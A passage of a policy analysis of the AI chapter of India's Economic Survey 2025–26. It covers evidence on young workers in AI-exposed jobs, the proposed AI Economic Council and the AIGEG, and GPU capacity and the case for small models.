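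The economists write that most workers in Denmark "benefit from the adoption of AI". They cite an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market* (Renault, 2025), which is a projection and contains no observed effects on workers. Renault took existing scores for how far AI can perform the tasks in each occupation and how likely it is to assist workers instead of replacing them, and applied them to 119 occupations in a 2023 labour survey. He estimates that 42.8% of Danish workers have high exposure and are likely to benefit, 20.8% have high exposure and are at risk of displacement, and 36.4% have low exposure.

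Renault also writes that most Danes are likely to benefit, but 42.8% is a majority only of the highly exposed workers. Denmark is also a doubtful guide to India because it ranks second on the Fund's index of preparedness for AI, and its government hopes AI will relieve expected labour shortages in the public sector. Many of the Danes who stand to gain are teachers and health professionals. The private-sector jobs that Renault found most at risk include those in business administration, sales, and information and communication technology, which overlap with the services India exports.

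The most serious problem is the Economic Survey 2025–26's use of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study based on records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The Survey cites it for the claim that the difference in job prospects between occupations highly exposed to AI and those less exposed "is minor". That is a fair description of workers of all ages taken together, but the paper's first finding is that employment fell substantially among workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service.

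In the November 2025 version, the latest before the Survey, employment of these young workers fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6–9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared young workers within the same firms, to remove the effect of whole firms growing or shrinking. In that comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 16% relative to those in the least exposed. Employment of software developers aged 22–25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak.

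Both results can be true because young workers are a small group. In a later ADP sample, they made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022, so even if one in ten of them had lost their jobs, total employment would have fallen by less than 1%. A policymaker who watches only total employment will miss the change. The result for young workers is more relevant to India because the country has many new graduates.

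The Economic Survey is inconsistent on this point. Paragraph 14.44, which argues for paid work during education, describes a world in which AI is "outperforming entry-level, educated workers". If so, the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs is not minor for the people entering them.

### The American evidence in 2026

The gap for young workers widened after the Survey appeared. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment of 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Actual employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. This happened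 mostly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

There was still no sign of mass displacement. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks 25,000 firms that use ADP, employment of all ages has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, against 2.0% in the least exposed, a gap of about three percentage points over three and a half years. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford University, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen slightly less for the most exposed fifth of workers (0.77 percentage points) than for the least exposed (0.85). The Budget Lab's follow-up studies in 2026 again found no link between exposure and total employment.

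It is less clear whether AI caused the gap for young workers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) presents evidence that conditions for exposed workers and recent graduates were already worsening before the chatbot's release. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York likewise found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall relative to others before the release. They also found that postings for junior and senior roles fell at similar rates, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which AI replaces beginners first. Brookings reports a similar finding by Iscenko and Millet that the decline in postings began in 2022.

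Brynjolfsson's team accepts part of this criticism. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that, with controls for firm-wide changes, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes at least some of the earlier fall to other causes. This is also a problem for Box XIV.1, because its break comes a year before the decline becomes significant.

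Interest rates do not explain the pattern well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates; construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. The reversal of pandemic hiring does not fully explain the pattern either. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, and they later fell below it.

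Other doubts remain. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and the estimates that control for firm-wide hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The outside studies in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's literature summary also disagree with one another. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger find that junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI, relative to firms that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard find the same age pattern in Denmark, but find no link to whether firms encourage their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler find that remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring.

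AI probably accounts for some of the gap, and for more of it since 2024 than before, but the size of its share is still unknown. Young workers have lost the most ground where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference.

### The risk to Indian IT services

None of the three studies in paragraph 14.5 uses Indian data, but two paragraphs later the Economic Survey 2025-26 identifies a danger specific to India. Foreign companies have long sent work there because skilled labour costs less. If AI can do that work for even less, they may no longer need to. The Survey warns that this could hollow out the IT industry's "core value proposition" if the industry adapts too slowly. It calls for Indian firms to move from doing back-office IT work for the world to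 building AI products and services.

The American results suggest why India's IT industry is vulnerable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people lost jobs in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, while experienced workers gained jobs where the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. ICRIER, a Delhi research institute, surveyed 651 Indian IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Its paper *AI and Jobs* describes the industry as resting on a vast number of developers who perform standardised, codifiable and repeatable tasks. Generative AI raises productivity fastest on these tasks.

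Freelance platforms are another early indicator because their clients, like an outsourcing firm's, can stop buying at short notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one platform on which writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Outsourcing could shift in the same way, with more work for specialists and less for beginners.

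Reports from India in 2026 fit this pattern. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported in October that the country's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer fresh graduates as AI changed the skills they wanted. Industry experts told CNA that India could later run short of experienced workers unless companies and universities did more to develop young talent. Each company saves money by recruiting fewer beginners, but this shrinks the pool of experienced workers from which they all hire.

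Business Today's *India adds 2.6 AI jobs for every role lost* (2026), published in August, gives a more encouraging figure. The ratio does not show how many jobs are involved, since it would be the same for 26 new jobs and 10 lost ones as for 2.6 million and 1 million. It also does not show who gets the new jobs. The same article reports that employers are moving away from mass recruitment and on-the-job training towards candidates who already have specialised AI skills, so a graduate who would once have joined an IT firm as a trainee may not qualify for the new jobs.

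The threat to IT services also shows a limit of the plan to pace adoption. The Indian government can slow the use of AI in its own offices and, with the right powers, in Indian companies, but it cannot stop a London bank from automating work it used to buy from Bengaluru. If Indian suppliers adopt AI more slowly than their foreign clients and competitors, they may lose whole contracts rather than just cut some of their staff. The case for holding back is therefore weaker for exporters than for domestic employers such as state governments.

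Nageswaran, the Chief Economic Adviser, has since put more emphasis on the danger to beginners. In June 2026 he still thought fear was driving the debate more than facts, according to Webindia123's *AI can be more disruptive* (2026), but he expected AI to affect labour markets more deeply than earlier technologies because it reaches cognitive and skill-based jobs at the same time. In July he urged industry to invest in skills and innovation. He thought the government had done its part with budget measures for global capability centres, the offices multinational companies run in India for their own technology and business work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *CEA Urges Industry To Invest In Skilling, Innovation To Counter AI Challenges* (2026).

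At a 2026 conference on management education, Nageswaran warned that AI was automating routine entry-level work and reducing the chances to learn on the job. The Free Press Journal reported his warning under the headline *'Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off'*. His warning is much closer to the findings on 22–25-year-olds than to the word "minor".

Such a change may be hard to see in India's employment statistics, because total employment could keep rising while the jobs that AI threatens disappear. ICPP, a policy centre at Ashoka University, calculates that the country added almost 10.4 crore (104 million) jobs between 2018 and 2025. Over the same period, more than 4 crore workers entered agriculture, while services added about 3.3 crore. Many Indians cannot afford to stay unemployed, so a graduate who fails to find office work may help on the family farm or take a job in a shop, and will then count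 as employed.

To detect the change, officials would need to know whom companies hire, at what age and for which tasks. ICPP points out that India has no equivalent of O*NET, the American survey of what each occupation involves, which researchers rely on to measure exposure to AI. The first phase of the Survey's roadmap is meant to produce evidence for regulators, but it includes no step to collect such data.

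## The bodies that would coordinate AI policy

The finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025–26 would have the proposed AI Economic Council track AI's effect on employment. The technical side of coordination is giving India's many small AI developers shared data, code and computing.

### Shared data, shared code and "AI-OS"

The Economic Survey 2025–26 lists fragmented data, uneven quality and incompatible systems among the problems that a decentralised strategy has to overcome (paragraph 14.38). Suppose a start-up wants to forecast onion prices in two states, but one state records prices per quintal (100 kilograms) for each market and the other records them per kilogram for each district. Without a common standard, the start-up and each of its competitors would have to reconcile the records before training a model.

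The Economic Survey 2025–26 proposes an initiative called "AI-OS", with the state as an investor. AI-OS would work with state and local institutions to release more anonymised, machine-readable datasets. It would also pool the capacity of existing data centres into a shared cloud and run common platforms where people could coordinate and audit open-source projects.

The Economic Survey compares AI-OS to UPI, the system Indians use to send money instantly between bank accounts, and to Aadhaar, the national identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. UPI and Aadhaar each perform one operation, so one technical specification could serve everyone. The comparison is loose because AI has no single operation to standardise, and a format that suits crop prices will not suit X-rays.

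UPI and Aadhaar are also opposite precedents for when to legislate. Parliament gave the Reserve Bank of India power over payment systems in 2007, nine years before UPI launched. The government began issuing Aadhaar numbers in 2010, but Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016, when about a billion people already had a number. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Act but struck down the provision that had let private companies use Aadhaar to verify customers, so companies that had built their checks around it had to change them. UPI, where the binding powers came first, is the better example of coordination.

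In paragraph 14.39, the Survey proposes a more modest project, a code repository that the government would host and developers would curate. Developers would use it to share code and build on one another's work, as programmers worldwide do on GitHub. The Survey places the repository in the first phase of its roadmap, which does not mention AI-OS by name.

India has one of the world's largest communities of open-source developers, and many of them use GitHub. A national site would therefore need to offer something GitHub does not, such as Indian datasets and subsidised computing alongside the code. The IndiaAI Mission's AIKosh platform is a natural starting point. It is already a shared library of AI models and tools for fields such as health and agriculture, according to FinTech BizNews' *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026).

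### The proposed AI Economic Council

According to paragraph 14.55, setting the pace of AI adoption would be one of the Council's most urgent responsibilities. It would work with companies on a roadmap for the next decade, covering which jobs AI will affect, where displacement will be concentrated, and how many jobs AI will automate or assist. Box XIV.5 of the Economic Survey gives the Council five principles:

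- Human welfare and economic inclusion take priority over AI adoption. Every major deployment or policy proposal must show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit.
- Policy must fit India's labour market, with its informal work, uneven skills, regional differences and limited safety nets. This requires labour impact assessments before deployment, with transition plans built in.
- Adoption should keep step with institutions and skills. The Council might have the power to sort uses into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer".
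- Skills policy has equal standing with technology policy, so retraining and education reform proceed alongside any push for AI.
- The state must draw strict lines around misuse of surveillance, monitoring of workers, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions.

The requirement to show a net benefit is the most demanding of these because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use AI. The principle of "Innovation over Restraint" in MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines instead puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict it. The Survey endorses the Guidelines as a foundation without reconciling the two. It also does not define a "major" deployment, so the Council could have anywhere from ten to ten thousand proposals to review each year.

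A ten-year roadmap of affected jobs would need frequent revision. Officials who drew one up in 2016 would probably have worried about lorry drivers and missed the systems that now write software. The roadmap's near-term entries could still be useful, for instance to a state government deciding which courses to fund.

The Economic Survey also says the Council should protect people's ability to think (paragraphs 14.57 to 14.59). It supports AI that supplements teachers and students, and opposes using AI as a substitute for critical and creative thinking. It cites a study from MIT and one from Microsoft as evidence that dependence on AI contributes to "cognitive atrophy". The Microsoft study relies on knowledge workers' reports of their own effort, so it cannot show a lasting loss of ability.

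### Sorting one use

To illustrate how the sorting might work, suppose a state-owned electricity company wants an AI voice system to take over from the 800 employees who answer customers' calls. Reports of power cuts make up 60% of the work, billing disputes 30%, and disconnections for unpaid bills 10%. The Council would judge readiness on the four criteria in Box XIV.5.

| Criterion | Power cuts | Billing disputes | Disconnections |
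|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many recorded calls with known outcomes | Patchy records in some districts | Few cases, many of them contested |
| Skills | Engineers can already check the reports | Staff need training to review the system's answers | Staff need training and legal knowledge |
| Legal framework | Errors are easy to correct | Customers need a way to appeal | Nobody has settled who is liable for a wrongful disconnection |
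| Capacity to absorb job changes | Up to 360 jobs at stake | Few jobs at stake in a trial in one district | At most 80 jobs at stake |
| Likely category | Unclear | Pilot | Defer |

The company's proposal contains three uses that belong in different categories, so the Council would have to classify tasks instead of products. The hardest use to classify is answering calls about power cuts, where the technology is most ready. If the system can handle three-quarters of these calls, it replaces 45% of the work, or 360 jobs. Judged on data, skills and law, this use belongs under "deploy now", but 360 dismissals in one town might be a reason to defer it.

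The Economic Survey gives no rule for weighing the criteria against one another. The Council could defer a use over a single bad score, which would hold back the most reliable of the three systems, or it could let good scores outweigh a bad one, in which case the labour criterion may never change a decision.

The company could avoid dismissals by phasing the cuts. If 30% of its staff leave each year, as can happen in call centres, it could shed 360 jobs in about 20 months by not replacing them. There would still be 360 fewer openings, and the American payroll data suggest that young people are hurt most when companies stop hiring. A labour impact assessment that counted only dismissals would leave out these lost openings.

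To make such a decision, the Council would need to hear of the plan before the company signed a contract. The product registrations proposed in paragraph 14.56 would only partly help, because a supplier can sell the same voice system to an airline or a hospital, and the system's effect on jobs depends on the buyer. The Council would also need figures on staffing, turnover and workload. Private companies treat these as confidential, and a company that wants approval has a reason to understate job losses, so somebody would have to check the figures.

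The plan leaves a bigger gap in the Council's powers than in its data. Box XIV.5 calls the Council a "coordinating authority" but gives it no legal basis, members, budget or right to demand information. As a central body, it could advise an electricity company owned by a state government or attach conditions to central funding. It would have even less influence over a private airline unless Parliament passed a law or an existing regulator acted.

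### What the government created

The Survey recommends keeping the Council separate from the AI Governance Group, the coordinating body proposed in the Guidelines. It describes the Group and its expert committee as a sound basis for light, incentive-based governance, while the Council would answer to "moral imperatives" as well as technological ones. Another, practical argument for separation is that a body that exists to promote AI will be reluctant to slow it down. But having two coordinating bodies would create a need to coordinate their work.

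The government chose a single body, forming the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) on April 13, 2026, through a two-page order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). According to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, the group formally implements the recommendations of both the Guidelines and the Survey.

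The AIGEG has ten members. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, and the junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chair. The others are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology, and MeitY. The committee that wrote the Guidelines had wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to lead the group. A minister has more influence with other ministries than an adviser does, but Vaishnaw is also responsible for the growth of the IT industry.

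The gaps in the AIGEG's membership matter more than its choice of chair. The group has to plan for displaced workers, but the ministries for labour, education and skills have no seat. Neither do the regulators that would oversee AI in their own sectors. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, listed the Reserve Bank, the securities, telecom and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board among those left out, and reported that this had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The AIGEG can invite these bodies to meetings, but they would have less reason to carry out its decisions than if they were members.

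Six of the nine terms of reference cover general governance, such as coordinating policy across ministries and regulators, studying gaps in the law and developing India's position on AI governance. The other three come almost word for word from the economists' plan for the Council.

| Function of the proposed Council | What the AIGEG took on |
|---|---|
| Ten-year roadmap of affected jobs and places | The whole task, in nearly the same words |
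| Sorting uses by readiness | The whole task, with the same four criteria |
| Labour impact assessment before deployment | A general duty to assess effects in advance and plan transitions; no assessment for each deployment |
| Proof of net benefit for major deployments | Nothing |
| Equal standing for skills policy | Nothing, although skills are one of the sorting criteria |
| Strict lines on surveillance, worker monitoring and discrimination | Nothing specific; a general duty to study emerging risks |

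The government therefore adopted the Council's analytical work and dropped the principles that would have constrained companies or ministries. MeitY also gave the group no budget, staff, deadlines, meeting schedule or duty to publish. The group can issue guidelines on holding companies to existing law, but it cannot penalise them.

On the same day, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) created the advisory committee. The AIGEG sets the direction, and the committee advises it on technical and policy questions, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026).

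MeitY's secretary, who also convenes the AIGEG, chairs the six-member committee. The two academics are Balaraman Ravindran, who led the work on the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. The other three members represent industry bodies for software, data security and hardware. There is no labour economist or trade unionist, and none of the committee's six terms of reference mentions jobs. In the order, MeitY still calls the parent body the "AI Governance Group", the name in the Guidelines, which suggests that officials wrote the committee's terms before the AIGEG took on its economic tasks. The AIGEG therefore has expert advice on technology and regulation but none on the employment questions it took over from the Council.

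In late April, unnamed officials said they expected the group to concentrate funding on a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). They also planned consultations to identify the jobs at risk and wanted a unified legal framework for AI companies. Results on that schedule would come between April and October 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the plan has worked. But the AIGEG has no money of its own and would have to steer other programmes' budgets.

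By early December 2026 there was no known public record of an AIGEG meeting, a jobs roadmap or a list of classified uses. The group may have met in private, but companies and workers cannot act on any classifications it has made until it publishes them.

### What the 762 problem statements measure

The most visible product of coordination in 2026 is a list of 762 problem statements for which AI might offer a solution, which the government collected from 62 ministries and departments. EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) reported the figure in October, but MeitY had already given it in a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on July 29.

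Accounts of that reply differ on who compiled the list. EconoTimes credits the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the work of ministries, and dates the exercise to the weeks after the AI summit in New Delhi in February. *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), from the news agency ANI, credits the IndiaAI Mission and describes an April workshop where ministries assessed their data, looked for possible uses and drew up AI roadmaps. Neither account describes the AIGEG as involved.

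By August, the IndiaAI Mission's programmes had also produced 62 prototypes and 20 deployed systems, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Dividing the 20 systems by the 762 problem statements does not show what share of the problems the government has solved, because the two figures come from separate documents and, as EconoTimes points out, officials have not matched the systems to the statements. Some of the 20 may address problems that are not on the list.

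The government has not set a date for choosing projects from the list, but ministries have gone ahead on their own. By February the railways were using acoustic sensors to detect elephants along 141 kilometres of track in the north-east, and had awarded tenders for another 981 kilometres. In May the department for public grievances launched Samadhan Didi, a voice chatbot that identifies which ministry should handle a complaint and works in 22 languages. The elephant system was running before the AIGEG existed and would surely have passed any sorting of projects, since it protects animals and trains and threatens few jobs. The chatbot's case is less clear, because it resembles the electricity company's voice system and could send a complaint to the wrong office.

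If one team needed two working days to sort each statement, the whole list would take 1,524 working days, or about six years. The AIGEG could shorten this by grouping similar requests. The list averages 12 statements per ministry or department, and several of these bodies probably want much the same chatbot or document reader. The number of ministries sharing one system would measure coordination better than the number of statements, but the government has not published that figure.

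### Whether deferring a use is regulation

A body that can defer a use of AI looks very much like a regulator, so giving it that power at the coordination stage would in effect introduce binding policy first. For a company with a finished product, deferral amounts to a ban of unknown length. It could be worse than an ordinary rule, which a company can read in advance and challenge in court, because Box XIV.5 includes no time limit, hearing or appeal. India has had bad experiences with permission systems, from the industrial licences that it largely abolished in 1991 to MeitY's advisory of March 2024.

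The best reply is that most of the early sorting would concern the government's own purchases. All 762 statements come from ministries and departments, and a ministry, like any customer, may decide not to buy a system yet. For private companies, the categories would be advice, which the state could back at most by controlling access to public data, contracts and programmes. The AIGEG could also reclassify a use much faster than Parliament could amend a statute, which might take years.

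This reply is sound for government purchases and also describes the AIGEG's legal position. The Indian constitution protects citizens' right to carry on a trade or business, and the state can restrict that right only through law, so an office order setting up a committee is not enough. But accepting the reply would mean giving up most of the Council's purpose, which was to slow job losses at private employers as well.

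The AIGEG's categories can have some force even if they bind nobody. A state-owned bank might treat "defer" as an instruction, and an insurer might refuse to cover a deferred use. The AIGEG should therefore publish its reasons and give each deferral an expiry date. When a private use does need to wait, a sector regulator will usually have to act. The Reserve Bank can already direct a bank to hold back a risky lending system, but it has no seat in the group that would decide which systems should wait.

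## Computing capacity and the case for small models

The second step in the finance ministry's sequence is to build capacity. The Economic Survey 2025-26 advises India to do this mainly around small, sector-specific models with open weights, because the country is short of the capital, chips, power and water that frontier models require. The Survey makes a strong case that India lacks the resources to compete at the frontier, but offers less evidence that the country can do without frontier models.

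### Four scarce inputs

The shortage of capital is the easiest constraint to measure. The Economic Survey cites projections that some companies will burn through half a trillion dollars in cash by 2030 as they build computing infrastructure (paragraph 14.20). The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget is about $1.3 billion, less than 0.3% of that amount. According to paragraph 14.13, trying to catch up would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs" and take money away from models that serve India's own priorities.

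Chips are scarce for political as well as commercial reasons. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have capped how many advanced GPUs India could buy, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Large buyers can also crowd out smaller ones. The Economic Survey cites OpenAI's deal for 40% of the world's supply of memory chips, made with two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced GPUs.

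Data centres also strain electricity grids and can destabilise them by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia drawing 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid at once, and operators had to act quickly to keep the grid stable. The Survey puts an AI data centre's water use at up to 2 million litres a day, and worldwide use at 560 billion litres a year.

The water figures are stronger evidence of a local problem than of a national one. Two million litres is roughly what 15,000 city residents use in a day at India's planning norm of 135 litres each, which is a serious burden for a town with failing wells. But India withdraws more than 600 trillion litres a year, mostly for irrigation, and all the world's data centres together would use less than 0.1% of that. State governments can avoid much of the problem by choosing sites carefully.

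Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of computing. A high-end GPU such as the Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs Rs 12 an hour at the economists' tariff of Rs 8 per kilowatt-hour. The lowest bid to supply an H100 to the IndiaAI Mission was around Rs 140 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Getting a grid connection is harder than paying for the electricity, because power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

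### Small models and open models

The Economic Survey describes two ways to develop AI (paragraph 14.31). Western leaders work from the top down, with frontier models, huge private investment and a few dominant companies. Elsewhere, according to the Survey, the norm is to work from the bottom up, with many developers building applications for particular sectors and the state coordinating them. China does not fit this division well. According to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion three days later.

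The Economic Survey describes the bottom-up approach as a necessity for India. Start-ups, universities and public agencies can afford to build small models, and a hospital or defence unit can run one on its own hardware without sending its records to an outside company.

To support its case for small models, the Economic Survey cites a 2025 technical paper by Peter Belcak and colleagues, *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI*. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. The paper argues that most of these steps are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool, so a small model can do them cheaply. But it recommends calling a large model for steps that need general reasoning or open-ended conversation. An Indian company that followed this advice would use frontier models less often but would still need a supplier for them.

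Box XIV.3 contains examples of what Indian developers have already done:

- AI-enabled farm networks have improved market access, price discovery and logistics for 1.8 million farmers in 12 states.
- In Pimpri-Chinchwad, near Pune, a municipal pilot uses AI to monitor learning in 18 classrooms across three schools. The economists report more engaged students and more focused teachers.
- In southern India, AI-assisted thermal imaging helps to detect breast cancer early in places with few specialists and little expensive equipment.

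Such projects are good evidence of demand for narrow applications, but weaker evidence about the size of model India needs, because the Survey doesn't report how large the models are or how a larger one would have performed. The farm figure counts the people the networks serve and doesn't measure how much their incomes rose. The Survey also reports no comparison group for the school pilot, so closer supervision could account for part of the software's apparent effect.

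The best open models are approaching the frontier, as the economists write in paragraph 14.37, but those closest to it are very large. The table estimates how much memory three open models need if each parameter is stored in four bits, or half a byte, which is a common way to shrink a model. The smallest, Dhīr 5B from the Indian company ZenteiQ, can run offline on a mobile phone, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). The middle one comes from Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up.

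| Model | Parameters | Memory at four bits each | Hardware needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhīr 5B | 5 billion | 2.5 GB | A recent phone |
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 52.5 GB | One GPU with 80 GB of memory |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | At least 18 such GPUs |

A district hospital can own the first of these. It would probably have to rent time in a data centre to use the third, so it would still depend on the scarce hardware that the economists want to avoid.

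### The simulation in Box XIV.2

The Economic Survey supports its preference for small models with a simulation of how Indian data centres might expand over ten years. The simulation is an agent-based model, a program in which many separate data-centre operators follow rules and affect one another. Each operator needs finance, GPUs and grid power to expand, and the model counts how many are waiting for each of these every quarter. The Survey describes the simulation as a stress test, not a forecast.

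In the baseline scenario, Indian demand for data-centre capacity grows by 24% a year. Electricity starts at Rs 8 per kilowatt-hour, operators borrow at 9%, and new power capacity takes 12 quarters to reach the grid. Investors reject projects with an expected return below 15%, their hurdle rate. India accounts for 4% of global demand for GPUs. The economists change some of these settings in two further scenarios.

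| | Baseline | Scenario 2: high foreign demand | Scenario 3: high domestic demand, easy finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in Indian demand | 24% | 24% | 32% |
| Indian demand after ten years | 8.6 times the start | 8.6 times the start | 16 times the start |
| Growth in foreign demand | Rate not published | Almost double the baseline rate | Same as baseline |
| India's share of global GPU demand | 4% | 4% | 6% |
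| Hurdle rate | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| What operators wait for | Finance at first, then GPUs | Finance for much longer, and GPUs | Finance briefly, then GPUs |

After ten years, demand in the third scenario is almost twice as high as in the baseline. At the baseline's 24% annual growth, demand reaches about 8.6 times its starting level (1.24 to the tenth power). At the third scenario's 32%, it reaches about 16 times that level (1.32 to the tenth power). Even in the baseline, demand grows by about 90% in the three years it takes to add power to the grid.

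In the baseline, operators first have trouble raising money because they need to build before they earn. As the price of computing rises, their revenue grows and lenders become more willing to fund them. After that, operators mostly wait for GPUs, in a queue that keeps growing. Grid power occasionally delays some of them.

In the second scenario, foreign buyers push up the price of GPUs, which also makes finance harder to get. Suppose a data centre costs Rs 100 crore and earns a fixed amount each year for five years, after which its equipment is worthless. It has to earn about Rs 30 crore a year to give investors a 15% annual return. If more expensive GPUs raise the cost to Rs 120 crore, it has to earn about Rs 36 crore a year, and some investors will pull out. Operators that raise the money still cannot be sure of getting GPUs.

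In the third scenario, investors accept a 10% return, so the same Rs 100 crore data centre needs to earn only about Rs 26 crore a year. The wait for finance shortens by two quarters. More operators then reach the stage of ordering GPUs, and the queue forms there instead.

Chip supply is a lasting bottleneck in all three runs, so the economists conclude that cheap finance and subsidies will not be enough. But they assumed much of this result. In their model, operators obtain GPUs partly by chance and after a minimum delivery time, and nothing in the box suggests that paying more improves an operator's odds.

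An invented example shows why that rule matters. Suppose two operators join the queue each quarter, and everyone in it has a 10% chance of receiving GPUs that quarter. The queue grows until it reaches 20, when an average of two operators leave each quarter. If easier finance brings in three new operators a quarter but leaves their chance at 10%, the queue grows to 30. If operators can also use the money to sign long contracts with suppliers, and this raises their chance to 30%, the queue settles at 10, even with three arrivals a quarter.

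Rationing by chance fairly describes the chip supply in a year when a government restricts exports or a supplier favours its largest customers. The description is harder to defend over a decade, because chipmakers build more factories when demand stays high.

The economists print no equations and do not give the probability of obtaining chips. They also report no sensitivity tests to show whether the result holds under small changes in the settings. The box has one chart for each scenario and no range of outcomes, although chance can make two runs with identical settings turn out differently. In the third scenario, the economists changed domestic demand, India's share of GPU demand and the financing terms all at once, so readers cannot tell which change lengthened the queue.

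In paragraph 14.36, the Economic Survey uses the simulation to argue for small models on local hardware, although no run includes such models. At most, the simulation shows that data-centre expansion is vulnerable to shocks in chip supply. Phones and personal computers also need imported chips, and a memory shortage can raise their prices. Every scenario also assumes strong demand, so the simulation could not have revealed a shortage of customers.

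### GPUs without enough customers

In October 2026, a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government therefore plans to let companies that supply GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission sell computing time to anyone in the world at commercial rates, so that they stay profitable until Indian demand picks up. Three months earlier, the IT minister had promised to add computing capacity to support the country's growing AI industry, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

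The mission's first bidding round drew offers of 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s. The total was a little over 38,000 by the AI summit in February 2026, where the government announced plans for another 20,000, according to IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026). The latest round will add 10,000. Even with all 20,000, the mission would have little more than half its target of 100,000.

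The government has approved little computing time by comparison. By August, 237 projects had received approval for 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The average project received about 39,000 hours, equivalent to 55 GPUs running for a month. Together, the projects would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. The approved total probably leaves out much of the computing for India's foundation models, which needs far more time, and some of the 38,000 GPUs may not be ready to use. But even ten times as many hours would keep all 38,000 busy for less than four months.

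This suggests that, for now, the mission has found it easier to attract GPUs than to get developers to use them, though it doesn't refute Box XIV.2, which covers data centres of all kinds over ten years. Developers may lack suitable data or staff who can train models, or they may find it simpler to pay for access to a finished foreign model. More GPUs would solve none of these problems. Low uptake therefore supports the economists' advice to put coordination before capacity.

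Under the terms of the latest bidding round, however, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to start-ups and researchers as they apply. At Rs 115 an hour, the average lowest bid in the first three rounds, running 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, nearly half of the mission's budget. At the lower and higher prices that one official gave as examples, the cost could be Rs 2,500 crore or Rs 7,400 crore. User fees would recover some of it.

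The guarantee moves the risk of weak demand from the companies to the government. It also ties public money to particular chips for longer than they are likely to stay near the state of the art. A guarantee with a break clause after two years would attract less investment, but it would fit the economists' warning about lock-in much better.

### Tax breaks and chip subsidies

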